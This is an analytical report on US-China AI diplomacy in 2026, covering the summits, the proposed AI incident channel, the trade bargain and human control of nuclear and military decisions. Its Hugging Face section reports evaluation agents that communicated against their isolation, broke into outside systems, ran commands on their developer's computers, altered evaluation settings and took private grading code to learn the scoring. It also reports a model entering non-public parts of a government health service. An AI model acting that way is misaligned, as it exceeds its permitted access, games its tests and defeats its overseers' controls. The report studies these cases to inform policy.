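Two days later, in answer to a journalist's question, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would start a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but Xinhua's report of his answer doesn't include a date for the dialogue, an official to lead it or a specific danger it would address. On 14 May, Bessent had described something narrower on television, a protocol to keep powerful models away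 from non-state actors. Both governments had now said publicly that they would talk about AI, but they described the purpose differently, and only Beijing had called it an agreement between the presidents.

The omission from the American list probably doesn't mean that Washington disputed Guo's account. The White House had written the list for American workers, farmers and industry, and a promise to hold talks offered them little. The list also left out tariffs. Fortune (2026) noted that China's Commerce Ministry had announced mutual tariff cuts a day earlier, while officials were still working out the details. Both the tariff cuts and the AI dialogue appeared in the two governments' texts in September, so Beijing's unilateral announcements proved accurate in these two cases.

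Opinions on the result of the May summit differed. In *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), a collection from the Washington think tank CSIS, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi judged that the summit had shown how little progress the two countries had made on AI, cyber operations and export controls. Xiao Qian, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), called the decision to start a dialogue significant after such a long gap. She helps run one of the unofficial dialogues and has an interest in official talks, but her point is valid. The presidents had reopened the subject, though they left everything about it to be settled later.

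### Washington, 23–25 September

Xi's state visit ended with two lists of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Xinhua carried Beijing's list about four hours later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the English version of the Chinese list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Tulsa Today reprinted the American text as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

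The lists share so many phrases that officials must have negotiated large parts of them together. Both recall that the two countries were allies in the Second World War. Both welcome a pair of giant pandas to Atlanta, and both use the same words to reject tolls on international waterways. The sentences on AI match almost as closely:

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
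| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

This is a clear advance on Woodside, where only the Americans gave the talks a purpose. The word "benefits" may prove important to Beijing. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout of the 24 September talks, reports that Xi used the same pair of words and added that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Chinese officials could cite the benefits of AI as a reason to discuss access to American technology, which Washington would rather keep off the agenda.

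According to the same readout, Xi also wanted the two sides to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and he insisted that AI stay under human control. Neither idea is in the eight points that Beijing published two days later, and there is no sign that Trump accepted either as a commitment.

Reports differed on the date of the next session. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, translated the American phrase into Chinese as "before November". China's Commerce Ministry then said on 28 September that the session would take place before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, so both governments presumably meant some time in November. The ministry also said that Bessent and He Lifeng would set up the dialogue as heads of the two trade delegations, under the existing arrangement for trade consultations. Beijing's eight points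 had not mentioned this.

The lists don't explain how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

Trump's remarks suggest that he saw the agreement as modest. Before the summit he posted that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and he claimed that China felt the same, Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He thought the country was at least a year ahead of China and said, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If Sputnik's account is right, he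 sounded warmer in private, telling Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

Trump could have meant all of this, since a government can warn another about an accident without slowing its own research or handing over a model. But comparing how each country tests its models, which Bessent proposed in November, would require some openness, which Trump had just said he didn't want.

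### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

The American list contains one claim about AI that is not in the Chinese list. According to the White House, the two presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" when describing "the applicable emerging technologies". Trump had been promoting the new name for some time. "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake," he told reporters.

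Trump's own account of Xi's reaction was weaker than the White House's. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a post in which he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. China's Foreign Ministry said on 26 September that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". It added that all parties could discuss the question further and seek consensus, which would be unnecessary if the two governments had already agreed on a name. The ministry politely avoided both adopting the term and contradicting Trump.

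NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, a syndicated Reuters report, quotes Beijing as saying it "valued" Washington's use of the term, a polite remark that could be mistaken for agreement. But Beijing used "AI" throughout its eight points and was still using it in November. The White House, by contrast, changed the wording on its website. The menu above the September fact sheet listed "Lead the World in AI" among the top priorities. By 20 November, when the White House published *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), the menu read "Lead the World in SI".

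Officials can work with two names as long as they mean the same thing by them. Trump appears to mean AI in general. Researchers, however, normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and by that definition an "SI incident" would be very rare. The word "applicable" in the American text adds to the ambiguity because it implies that the new name covers only some AI technologies. A government could avoid reporting an embarrassing failure by saying that the system involved was AI but not SI. Beijing's term is too broad, covering everything from spam filters to frontier models.

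Beijing may have held back for several reasons. Doubts about very powerful AI had come up in the unofficial dialogues, so it would be odd for the Chinese government to endorse a name that takes such AI for granted. It would also have looked strange for Xi to rename a field of Chinese industrial policy at an American president's request.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

The third meeting, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, lasted about an hour. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. In September he had spoken of exchanging views. Coordination would go further, though he didn't say what the two governments should coordinate.

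Trump told reporters that he and Xi were both very interested in SI but thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Vladimir Putin, who joined the two for a meeting in Shenzhen, said that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch certain uses of AI to prevent security threats.

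These statements confirm that both presidents favour some precautions, but not that they both favour any particular one. Human control comes closest to a confirmed shared position. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi wanted people involved in major military decisions, but Xi's phrase was about AI in general.

Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted that Beijing called for managing AI's safety risks in its readout but did not mention the chips. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University found the omission unsurprising because Beijing wanted to emphasise the general direction of relations. Xi could still discuss AI safety with Trump during a new dispute over chips.

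### The rest of the bargain

AI is the seventh of eight points in Beijing's September list. Most of what the two governments negotiated in 2026 was about goods, and much of it depended on the trade truce.

Each government had suspended measures that the other disliked. Beijing had promised to lift its restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, Washington agreed to suspend higher tariffs, hold back trade measures over Chinese shipbuilding and delay a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, all until 10 November 2026. On 23 September Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months to give negotiators time for a larger deal.

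Other parts of the bargain moved from one summit to the next:

| Subject | Beijing, May | Washington, September | Shenzhen, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Trade | The presidents create it | Better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction | First meeting held by video on 13 November |
| Farm goods | China promises to buy at least $17 billion a year through 2028, besides soybeans | The board starts a working group on access to markets | Trump says he will ask Xi to do more for American farmers |
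| Rare earths | China promises to address shortages | The two sides "continue to work" on shortages | Greer had complained again earlier in the month |
| Iran | No nuclear weapon, no tolls in the Strait of Hormuz | No nuclear weapon, no tolls on international waterways | Trump raises the weapon and the strait again |

The presidents designed the Board of Trade for "non-sensitive" goods. American exports on its list include seafood, logs, cosmetics and medical devices, and the imports include toys, holiday decorations and children's car seats. Advanced chips are highly sensitive, so disputes over them have no obvious place on the board. In May, China also agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, and in September it agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years.

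Even a jointly negotiated list could hide disagreements. On Iran, the White House wrote that the country "can never have a nuclear weapon", while Beijing wrote instead that Iran should honour its own commitment not to develop one. Trump was also under pressure at home to confront Xi over reports that Beijing had given Tehran intelligence for attacks on American troops, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. He said he had raised Iran with Xi, and the agreement on AI came out the same evening.

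Taiwan came up at the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, though it is not among Beijing's eight points. Trump had called American arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip". In early September a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank. In Washington, Xi asked the United States to oppose "Taiwan independence". According to Xinhua, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support it, which is less than Xi had asked for.

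Nothing public suggests that either president offered a concession on AI in return for one on Taiwan, farm goods or rare earths. But the AI dialogue depends on the two governments getting along well enough to hold summits, and a decision on the arms package or a return of the tariffs could end that.

### What summits do for the AI talks

Both attempts at official AI talks began with a meeting between the two presidents, at Woodside in 2023 and in Beijing in 2026. In 2025 Xi only suggested cooperation, and no talks followed. Officials on both sides seem to need their leaders' permission to discuss a subject so close to military power and industrial rivalry.

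In Beijing's September list, the presidents give such permission on trade. They endorse the results of the trade consultations "and give instructions that they be implemented". The point about AI includes no such instruction. But the Commerce Ministry counted the AI agreement among the results of those consultations, so Chinese officials can probably claim to be acting on Xi's orders.

A summit also sets a deadline. The May meeting set no date for AI talks, and they were delayed until 20 September, three days before Xi was due in Washington. The White House published the agreement on the 25th.

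Under deadlines of this kind, officials tend to settle for what they can finish in time. The presidents could announce an incident channel before anyone had decided what counts as an incident. CNA suggested that the biggest result of the Washington summit was perhaps the announcement that the leaders would keep meeting.

The Board of Trade and the AI dialogue both had work to do after the Washington meeting, so it is fair to compare their progress in November. The board held its first meeting six days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and its farm working group was due to meet afterwards. There is no public record of an AI dialogue session that month. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to build trust. That is sensible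 up to a point, but farmers and exporters will complain if the board does nothing, whereas hardly anyone outside the two governments can tell whether an AI dialogue is late or how a delay has harmed them.

The vague phrase "risks and benefits" allowed Trump to promise Americans that he would not slow down while Xi spoke of human control, and neither had to disown the text. More precise wording might not have lasted the week. But the people who will run an incident channel can't work with "minimal safeguards" until someone defines the term. Trump has said that he and Xi have not tried to define it, so that job falls to the dialogue.

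The talks also depend on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump leaves office in January 2029 at the latest, and the previous American president's AI talks with China did not continue after his term. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's basic approach to China had not changed after the Republican losses in the midterm elections. Zhu was more worried and warned of renewed anti-China feeling in Washington.

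Some Chinese scholars see lower-level work as a remedy. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that September's emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make stability more durable. Sun Chenghao of CISS said frequent summits are worth having once they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The Board of Trade has begun to look like such an institution. The AI dialogue has two names and two leaders, but it has not yet met without a summit a few days away.

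The next summit is the G20 on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort at Doral, near Miami. Xi has said he intends to attend, which would make it the presidents' fourth meeting of the year and probably their last before the trade truce runs out.

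## The incident channel: what would be reported, by whom and when

An incident channel is an agreed line for each government to alert the other to a serious AI incident. Trump and Xi promised one at the September summit, in a single sentence on each side's list of results. Duty officers would handle most of the communication, ideally early enough that the presidents never had to speak. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called the channel "nuclear-hotline-style" in the headline, but that term suggests a call between the two presidents in the middle of a crisis.

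### Alerts and hotlines

Governments have several ways of talking to each other about dangerous events:

| | Who talks | What starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Heads of government | A leader decides to use it | Washington–Moscow link, 1963 |
| Military crisis line | Defence ministers or commanders | A dangerous encounter or a tense period | US-China defence telephone line, 2008 |
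| Routine information sharing | Working-level staff | The calendar | US-China maritime safety talks, November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Duty officers or technical staff | An event that meets an agreed threshold | Contact points for nuclear accidents, 1986 |

In an incident channel, the event itself is supposed to trigger a message, however bad relations are at the time. A leader, by contrast, can go a whole term without using a hotline. Routine meetings are too slow for emergencies such as a collision. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two navies spent three days in November reviewing a year of encounters at sea and in the air and choosing topics for 2027.

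The lines can overlap. News of AI agents inside a power grid could reach both presidents within an hour, and an accident with an AI-guided drone should probably be reported on a military line.

### What the two governments have disclosed

The sentences from the summit promise a channel but give no details. In November Bessent added, in EconoTimes' paraphrase, that either government could swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models.

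The public description of the channel leaves out most of what a duty officer would need to know. EconoTimes listed three gaps: who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify, and what either side should do after an alert. The only public indication of timing is the word "swiftly", and there is no stated duty to reply. The governments have not announced that the channel is open. The Straits Times reported that on 10 November Bessent was still describing an agreement to establish it.

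Even the word "its" causes problems. A criminal in a third country could download a Chinese open-weight model, strip out the safeguards and use it against an American hospital. The model would be Chinese, but Beijing might learn of the attack from the news. On 20 November Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, Reuters reported. Washington may therefore expect warnings that Beijing cannot give. A workable rule would require a government to report what it knows about and let the victim's government ask about the rest.

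Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A direct line between Washington and Beijing is compatible with that position, but filling the gaps with an international agency that receives alerts and passes them on probably isn't.

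The previous attempt, the Geneva channel, disappeared after the change of American president, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed it. A channel that depends on Bessent's and He Lifeng's offices could disappear for the same reason. It would last longer with permanent staff and a phone number that someone answers at night.

### What older agreements required

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common idea of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In China, Tsinghua CISS has published a similar warning about AI-enabled cyber incidents.

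The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a comparable problem in their agreement of 30 September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each also had to report signs of interference with its missile warning systems if it could create the same risk. In less clear cases, either government could volunteer information or ask for it. Urgent messages were to go mainly over the leaders' hotline, which carried text rather than speech.

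The 1971 rule covers "unexplained" incidents, so a government has to report before it knows the cause. This is useful because understanding an incident may take days, and the danger of a mistaken response is greatest in the first hours. The threshold is also practical because it depends on whether the incident could start a war, not on how technically remarkable it is. An AI version would require each government to report any incident that the other could reasonably mistake for an attack.

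The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of the 28th, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In response, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and both China and the United States belong to it. A state must report "forthwith" any accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It first gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds the cause, the likely development and its measurements as they become available. It must also answer requests for further information promptly and keep a contact point reachable at all hours.

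This agreement covers nearly everything missing from the AI channel. Its threshold is harm that may cross a border, so a government does not have to report every failure inside its own laboratories. It also allows a first message to be incomplete, which matters for AI because engineers can take weeks to work out why a model behaved the way it did.

However, the convention has no penalty for failing to report, and each state judges for itself whether a release is significant. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its plant there was the source, and no government has accepted responsibility. Other countries can measure radioactive material that crosses their borders, but a model that escapes its operators' control may leave traces only in one company's logs.

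The closest precedent between the United States and China is their defence telephone line. They agreed on it in 2008, and officials usually arrange calls beforehand. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended the line in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have rarely used it since. Having a line evidently doesn't oblige either side to answer, so the AI agreement should specify who answers and how soon.

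### The unanswered calls

Rush Doshi, who negotiated the first AI talks for Biden, told the Wall Street Journal that the fundamental question is whether the Chinese would use a hotline at all, "which historically they haven't done". Mint reports that he gave two examples of Chinese officials not answering, when an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001 and when a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

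The two cases differ. In 2001 the defence telephone line didn't exist, so the Americans were trying other contacts, and Chinese officials may not have known what they were allowed to say. In 2023 Beijing deliberately refused a call. After an American fighter shot down the balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry declined, saying that shooting it down had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks.

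If the problem is that officials lack the authority to respond, better design could help. A Chinese official who answers the telephone has to say something, and may not dare to until the leadership has settled its position. With a written alert, he could confirm receipt and pass it up without speaking for China. The Washington–Moscow hotline works in writing, and operators at both ends exchange test messages around the clock, so they would notice at once if the other side failed to respond. Beijing and Washington could run similar tests from the first day, and we would learn more from a few months of results than from further debate about 2001.

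A warning that a piece of software is spreading can be useful even if Beijing never replies, as long as someone there reads it, but a question such as "Was this you?" is useless without an answer. The AI channel would carry both warnings and questions, and Doshi's objection applies fully only to the questions.

A better-designed channel won't help if one side deliberately refuses to use it. Beijing withheld contact to protest US actions in 2022 and 2023. It could do so again after an arms sale to Taiwan or a new chip rule, and the AI dialogue is easy to suspend because it is part of the trade consultations. The most hopeful reply is that in many AI incidents neither government would blame the other. If criminals attacked banks in both countries, Beijing would lose by refusing to listen. But an incident that looked like an American attack on China, or the reverse, would provoke the same kind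 of anger that stopped the earlier calls. I think few would dispute that Doshi is right about those cases, where a misunderstanding would do the most damage.

### The military memorandum

The September summit also produced a promise about military crises. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added to its eight points that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither government had announced a signature by 6 December.

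Officials have at least been working on a channel. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that a working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A Pentagon director for China policy and a Chinese senior colonel led the two sides. UA.News reports that they discussed additional channels and faster ways to exchange information.

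The delay seems to come from Washington. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing proposed the memorandum and is keen to have it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. Experts told the Post that the existing arrangements suit accidental collisions but not a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. According to 中国军网's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), a transcript of the Chinese defence ministry's monthly press conference, a reporter asked on 26 November whether the ministry would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. The spokesman replied that the two militaries kept up regular dialogue and that relations were generally stable, but he didn't mention the memorandum.

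Beijing's eagerness is some evidence that it does sometimes want crisis lines, though signing a memorandum is easier than answering a call. Which incidents the memorandum covers also matters for AI. The navies should obviously talk if an AI-guided drone hits a ship, but if unknown software disables a port, nobody may know for hours whether soldiers, criminals or a malfunctioning model did it. Sending the first alert to both the military line and the AI channel would take very little effort, and the duty officer wouldn't have to guess which one to use.

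### The Hugging Face break-in

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

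OpenAI also described an episode on 19 July, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). Five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

People learned of all this in stages. OpenAI ran the evaluation and held the records, so it could best explain what had happened. Hugging Face could see the effects on its own systems, but no one can tell from an intruder's traffic whether a person or a model is behind it. METR's findings were public in August. By 21 September at the latest, the US government knew enough for Bessent to blame OpenAI's management on television.

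Neither government had to tell the other anything, since the presidents agreed on the channel only in late September. Whether a similar break-in would qualify today depends on the rule:

- Under a rule like that of 1986, Washington would have to report if harm might cross a border. Hugging Face has users all over the world, and Chinese companies publish their models there, so tampering with its files could have affected them. The episode on OpenAI's own computers would stay private.
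- Under a rule like that of 1971, Washington would have to report if Beijing might take the event for an attack. An American company's agents breaking into an American-based platform would probably not qualify.
- Under Bessent's wording, the incident would have to be "serious", and Washington would decide whether it was.

The case would have been much harder if the agents had broken into ModelScope, a similar platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders operating from American computers, and a state attack would have been a reasonable first guess. Washington would have needed to send an alert within hours that Beijing would believe.

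This is plausible. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June. That also happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and the company found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Australia is an American ally, and the same discovery in a Chinese ministry would have been much more awkward.

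The first alert in such a case would have to come from the company, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators between one and four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and it counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. If the channel's time limit starts when the government finds out, the most important days could pass before the company reports, without anyone breaking the agreement.

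The other difficulty is that Beijing might not believe the alert, since a government that really had attacked could also send one and call the attack an accident. To be convincing, Washington would have to make a small concession, such as sharing log extracts, naming a person at the company or promising to shut the agents down while Beijing watched the traffic stop.

### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes fears that attackers using AI would move faster than the people installing the fixes, and reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia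 Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had exploited the flaws on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

It is hard to say whether this was an AI incident. No model malfunctioned or escaped, and the researchers used AI for a legitimate purpose. But the possible harm was far wider than at Hugging Face, and it threatened both countries equally. A definition based on AI misbehaviour would exclude this case, while one that covered every serious flaw found with AI would overwhelm the duty officers with reports, because researchers now find a great many such flaws.

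Timing matters more than the definition. Before the leak, the researchers were right to tell PHP's developers and almost nobody else. Telling two governments would have made a leak more likely, and both have intelligence services that might want to exploit such a flaw before anyone fixes it. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws they discover or keep them secret. Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and forbid people to share undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker.

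Once word was out, secrecy protected nobody, and a short message between the governments could have helped. Without describing the flaws, it might have said that they were real, when the fix would arrive, and that hosting companies should have staff ready. After the fix was public, the channel would have added little, since everyone could read the same announcement. The useful period was therefore perhaps a day or two, and a channel that needed a vice premier's approval would have missed it.

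### When a government gains by reporting

A government that reports an incident hopes the other side will help, for example by shutting down infected servers or holding back from retaliation, but the report also reveals a weakness. The government gains if the harm the warning could prevent, multiplied by the chance that the warning helps, is greater than the harm from revealing the weakness.

Suppose an American company loses control of AI agents that are spreading through rented servers, some of them in China. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Quick action by Chinese operators would save the United States $200 million, and a warning has a 10 per cent chance of leading to such action, so the expected gain from sending one is $20 million. If a full technical report would reveal weaknesses worth $30 million to a rival, Washington loses $10 million on balance by sending it and will prefer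 to keep quiet.

| Illustrative message | Expected gain | Cost of revealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical report | $20 million | $30 million | −$10 million |
| Short alert, effects only | $16 million | $15 million | +$1 million |
| Full report when Beijing may suspect an attack | $70 million | $30 million | +$40 million |

The short alert describes what is happening and lists which servers Beijing should check, but leaves out how the agents escaped. This makes it slightly less useful, with an 8 per cent chance of helping, but halves the downside. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends a similar approach for the wider dialogue, telling EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive.

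The last row covers the chance that Beijing mistakes the agents for an American attack and responds in a way that costs the United States $5 billion. If the warning lowers that chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it is worth another $50 million. This small reduction in a very large danger is worth more than everything else in the table, which is a good reason to borrow the 1971 threshold.

Mutual reporting changes the calculation because each government also receives warnings. Suppose each has one such incident a year, and a full report from the other side is worth $30 million to the country that receives it. Washington loses $10 million on the report it sends and gains $30 million from the one it receives, so it comes out $20 million ahead. This gives Washington a reason to report only if Beijing's reports depend on Washington's. If Beijing would report anyway, Washington does best by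 receiving Beijing's reports and sending none. In this example, Washington gains on average by reporting if there is more than a one in three chance that doing so secures a report in return.

Two problems could undermine the exchange. First, neither government can easily tell when the other has withheld a report, so it can't respond by withholding its own. Leaks, lawsuits and outside investigators make American silence easier to discover than Chinese silence, and Washington may reasonably suspect that it would comply more often than Beijing. Second, one country may have more incidents to report than the other. If American companies run more of the most capable models and Washington sends three full reports for every one it receives, its gain falls to zero. Trump, who wants to protect the American lead, could use this argument against detailed reporting. It doesn't apply to short alerts, which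 are worth sending even if nothing comes back.

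## Human control of nuclear weapons and military action

A rule on human control is meant to keep a machine from starting a conflict, while an incident channel is for use after something has gone wrong. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi extended the idea to major military operations. Both governments published the nuclear statement, but only American officials have described the wider agreement.

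### Degrees of human control

"Human control" can mean a great deal or very little. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a radar station:

| Degree | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Chooses the radar and orders the strike | Guides the missile |
| Approving | Says yes or no to a proposed strike | Finds the radar and proposes the strike |
| Interrupting | Watches, and can call the attack off | Finds the radar and attacks unless someone stops it |
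| Relying on machine-made intelligence | Orders the strike, trusting the report | Produces the report that the building is a radar station |

Soldiers often use "human in the loop" to mean that a person must approve an action, and "human on the loop" to mean that a person can interrupt it. People can rely on machine-made intelligence whatever form human control takes. For example, an officer may have full authority over a strike but rely solely on a machine's assessment of what is in the building.

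Real weapons combine these degrees of human control. In many drones used in Ukraine, AI takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If a pilot has already picked the target, a person has made the main decision. A lethal autonomous weapon leaves more of the decision to the machine. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that once someone activates such a weapon, it attacks whatever matches a stored description of a target, so the operator may not know what it will hit, or when or where. Human control ends at launch if the operator also can't call the weapon back.

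### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The next sentence of the readout calls for prudence in developing military AI but names no particular system. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also included the statement on nuclear weapons, so there is little doubt that both sides accepted it. Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He also called it an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, WUTC (2024) reported.

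Little is public about the long negotiations behind the statement, but earlier documents show what the United States wanted. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar promise that year, which Washington was pressing Beijing to match before the Geneva talks. The final document of a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul used nearly the same words, but China did not endorse it. Two months later, Xi accepted a narrower sentence that covered only "the decision" itself.

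China may have declined the Seoul document because it objected to the longer wording, or for other reasons. Either way, the Lima sentence doesn't cover the information a leader receives before giving the order or how the order is carried out.

The information that reaches the leader may matter most. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. The Lima statement would allow a government to replace an officer like Petrov with an AI system that passed warnings directly to the country's leader. The leader would still make the decision, but with perhaps ten minutes to do so and no sceptical officer to check the warning first. The Pentagon believes that China is building the satellites and radars it would need to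 launch its own missiles before incoming ones land. If so, Chinese leaders will face the same time pressure as American ones.

Decision-support software raises a similar problem. A leader who chooses from three options on a screen has made a decision, even if the software left out the option to wait. The statement also doesn't specify which human must be in control, so control by a submarine captain would satisfy the wording as well as control by a president.

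A rule that kept machines out of early warning altogether would be hard to write and probably unwise. Nobody can watch for missile launches across a continent by eye, and better software might have recognised the sunlight in 1983. A more practical addition would require a person to check any warning against a second, independent sensor before it reached the leader.

The statement is a political declaration, and one of the two presidents who made it is out of office. Some senators want to write the American side of it into law. The Senate's version of this year's defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

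### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

In his CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, Bessent described the new agreement in three ways, which The Straits Times quotes:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would cover everything down to a single drone.
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This leaves out small actions but covers large ones from start to finish.
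- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This covers only the start.

A lawyer would read Bessent's remarks as three different rules. He was speaking off the cuff and probably didn't intend the differences, but no written text shows which version the presidents accepted.

In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times, Xi called for human control of AI in general terms, without mentioning military decisions. The account presents this as Xi's own call rather than an agreement with Trump. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". A rule on military AI would fit in such a plan, but Xinhua doesn't link the plan to military AI.

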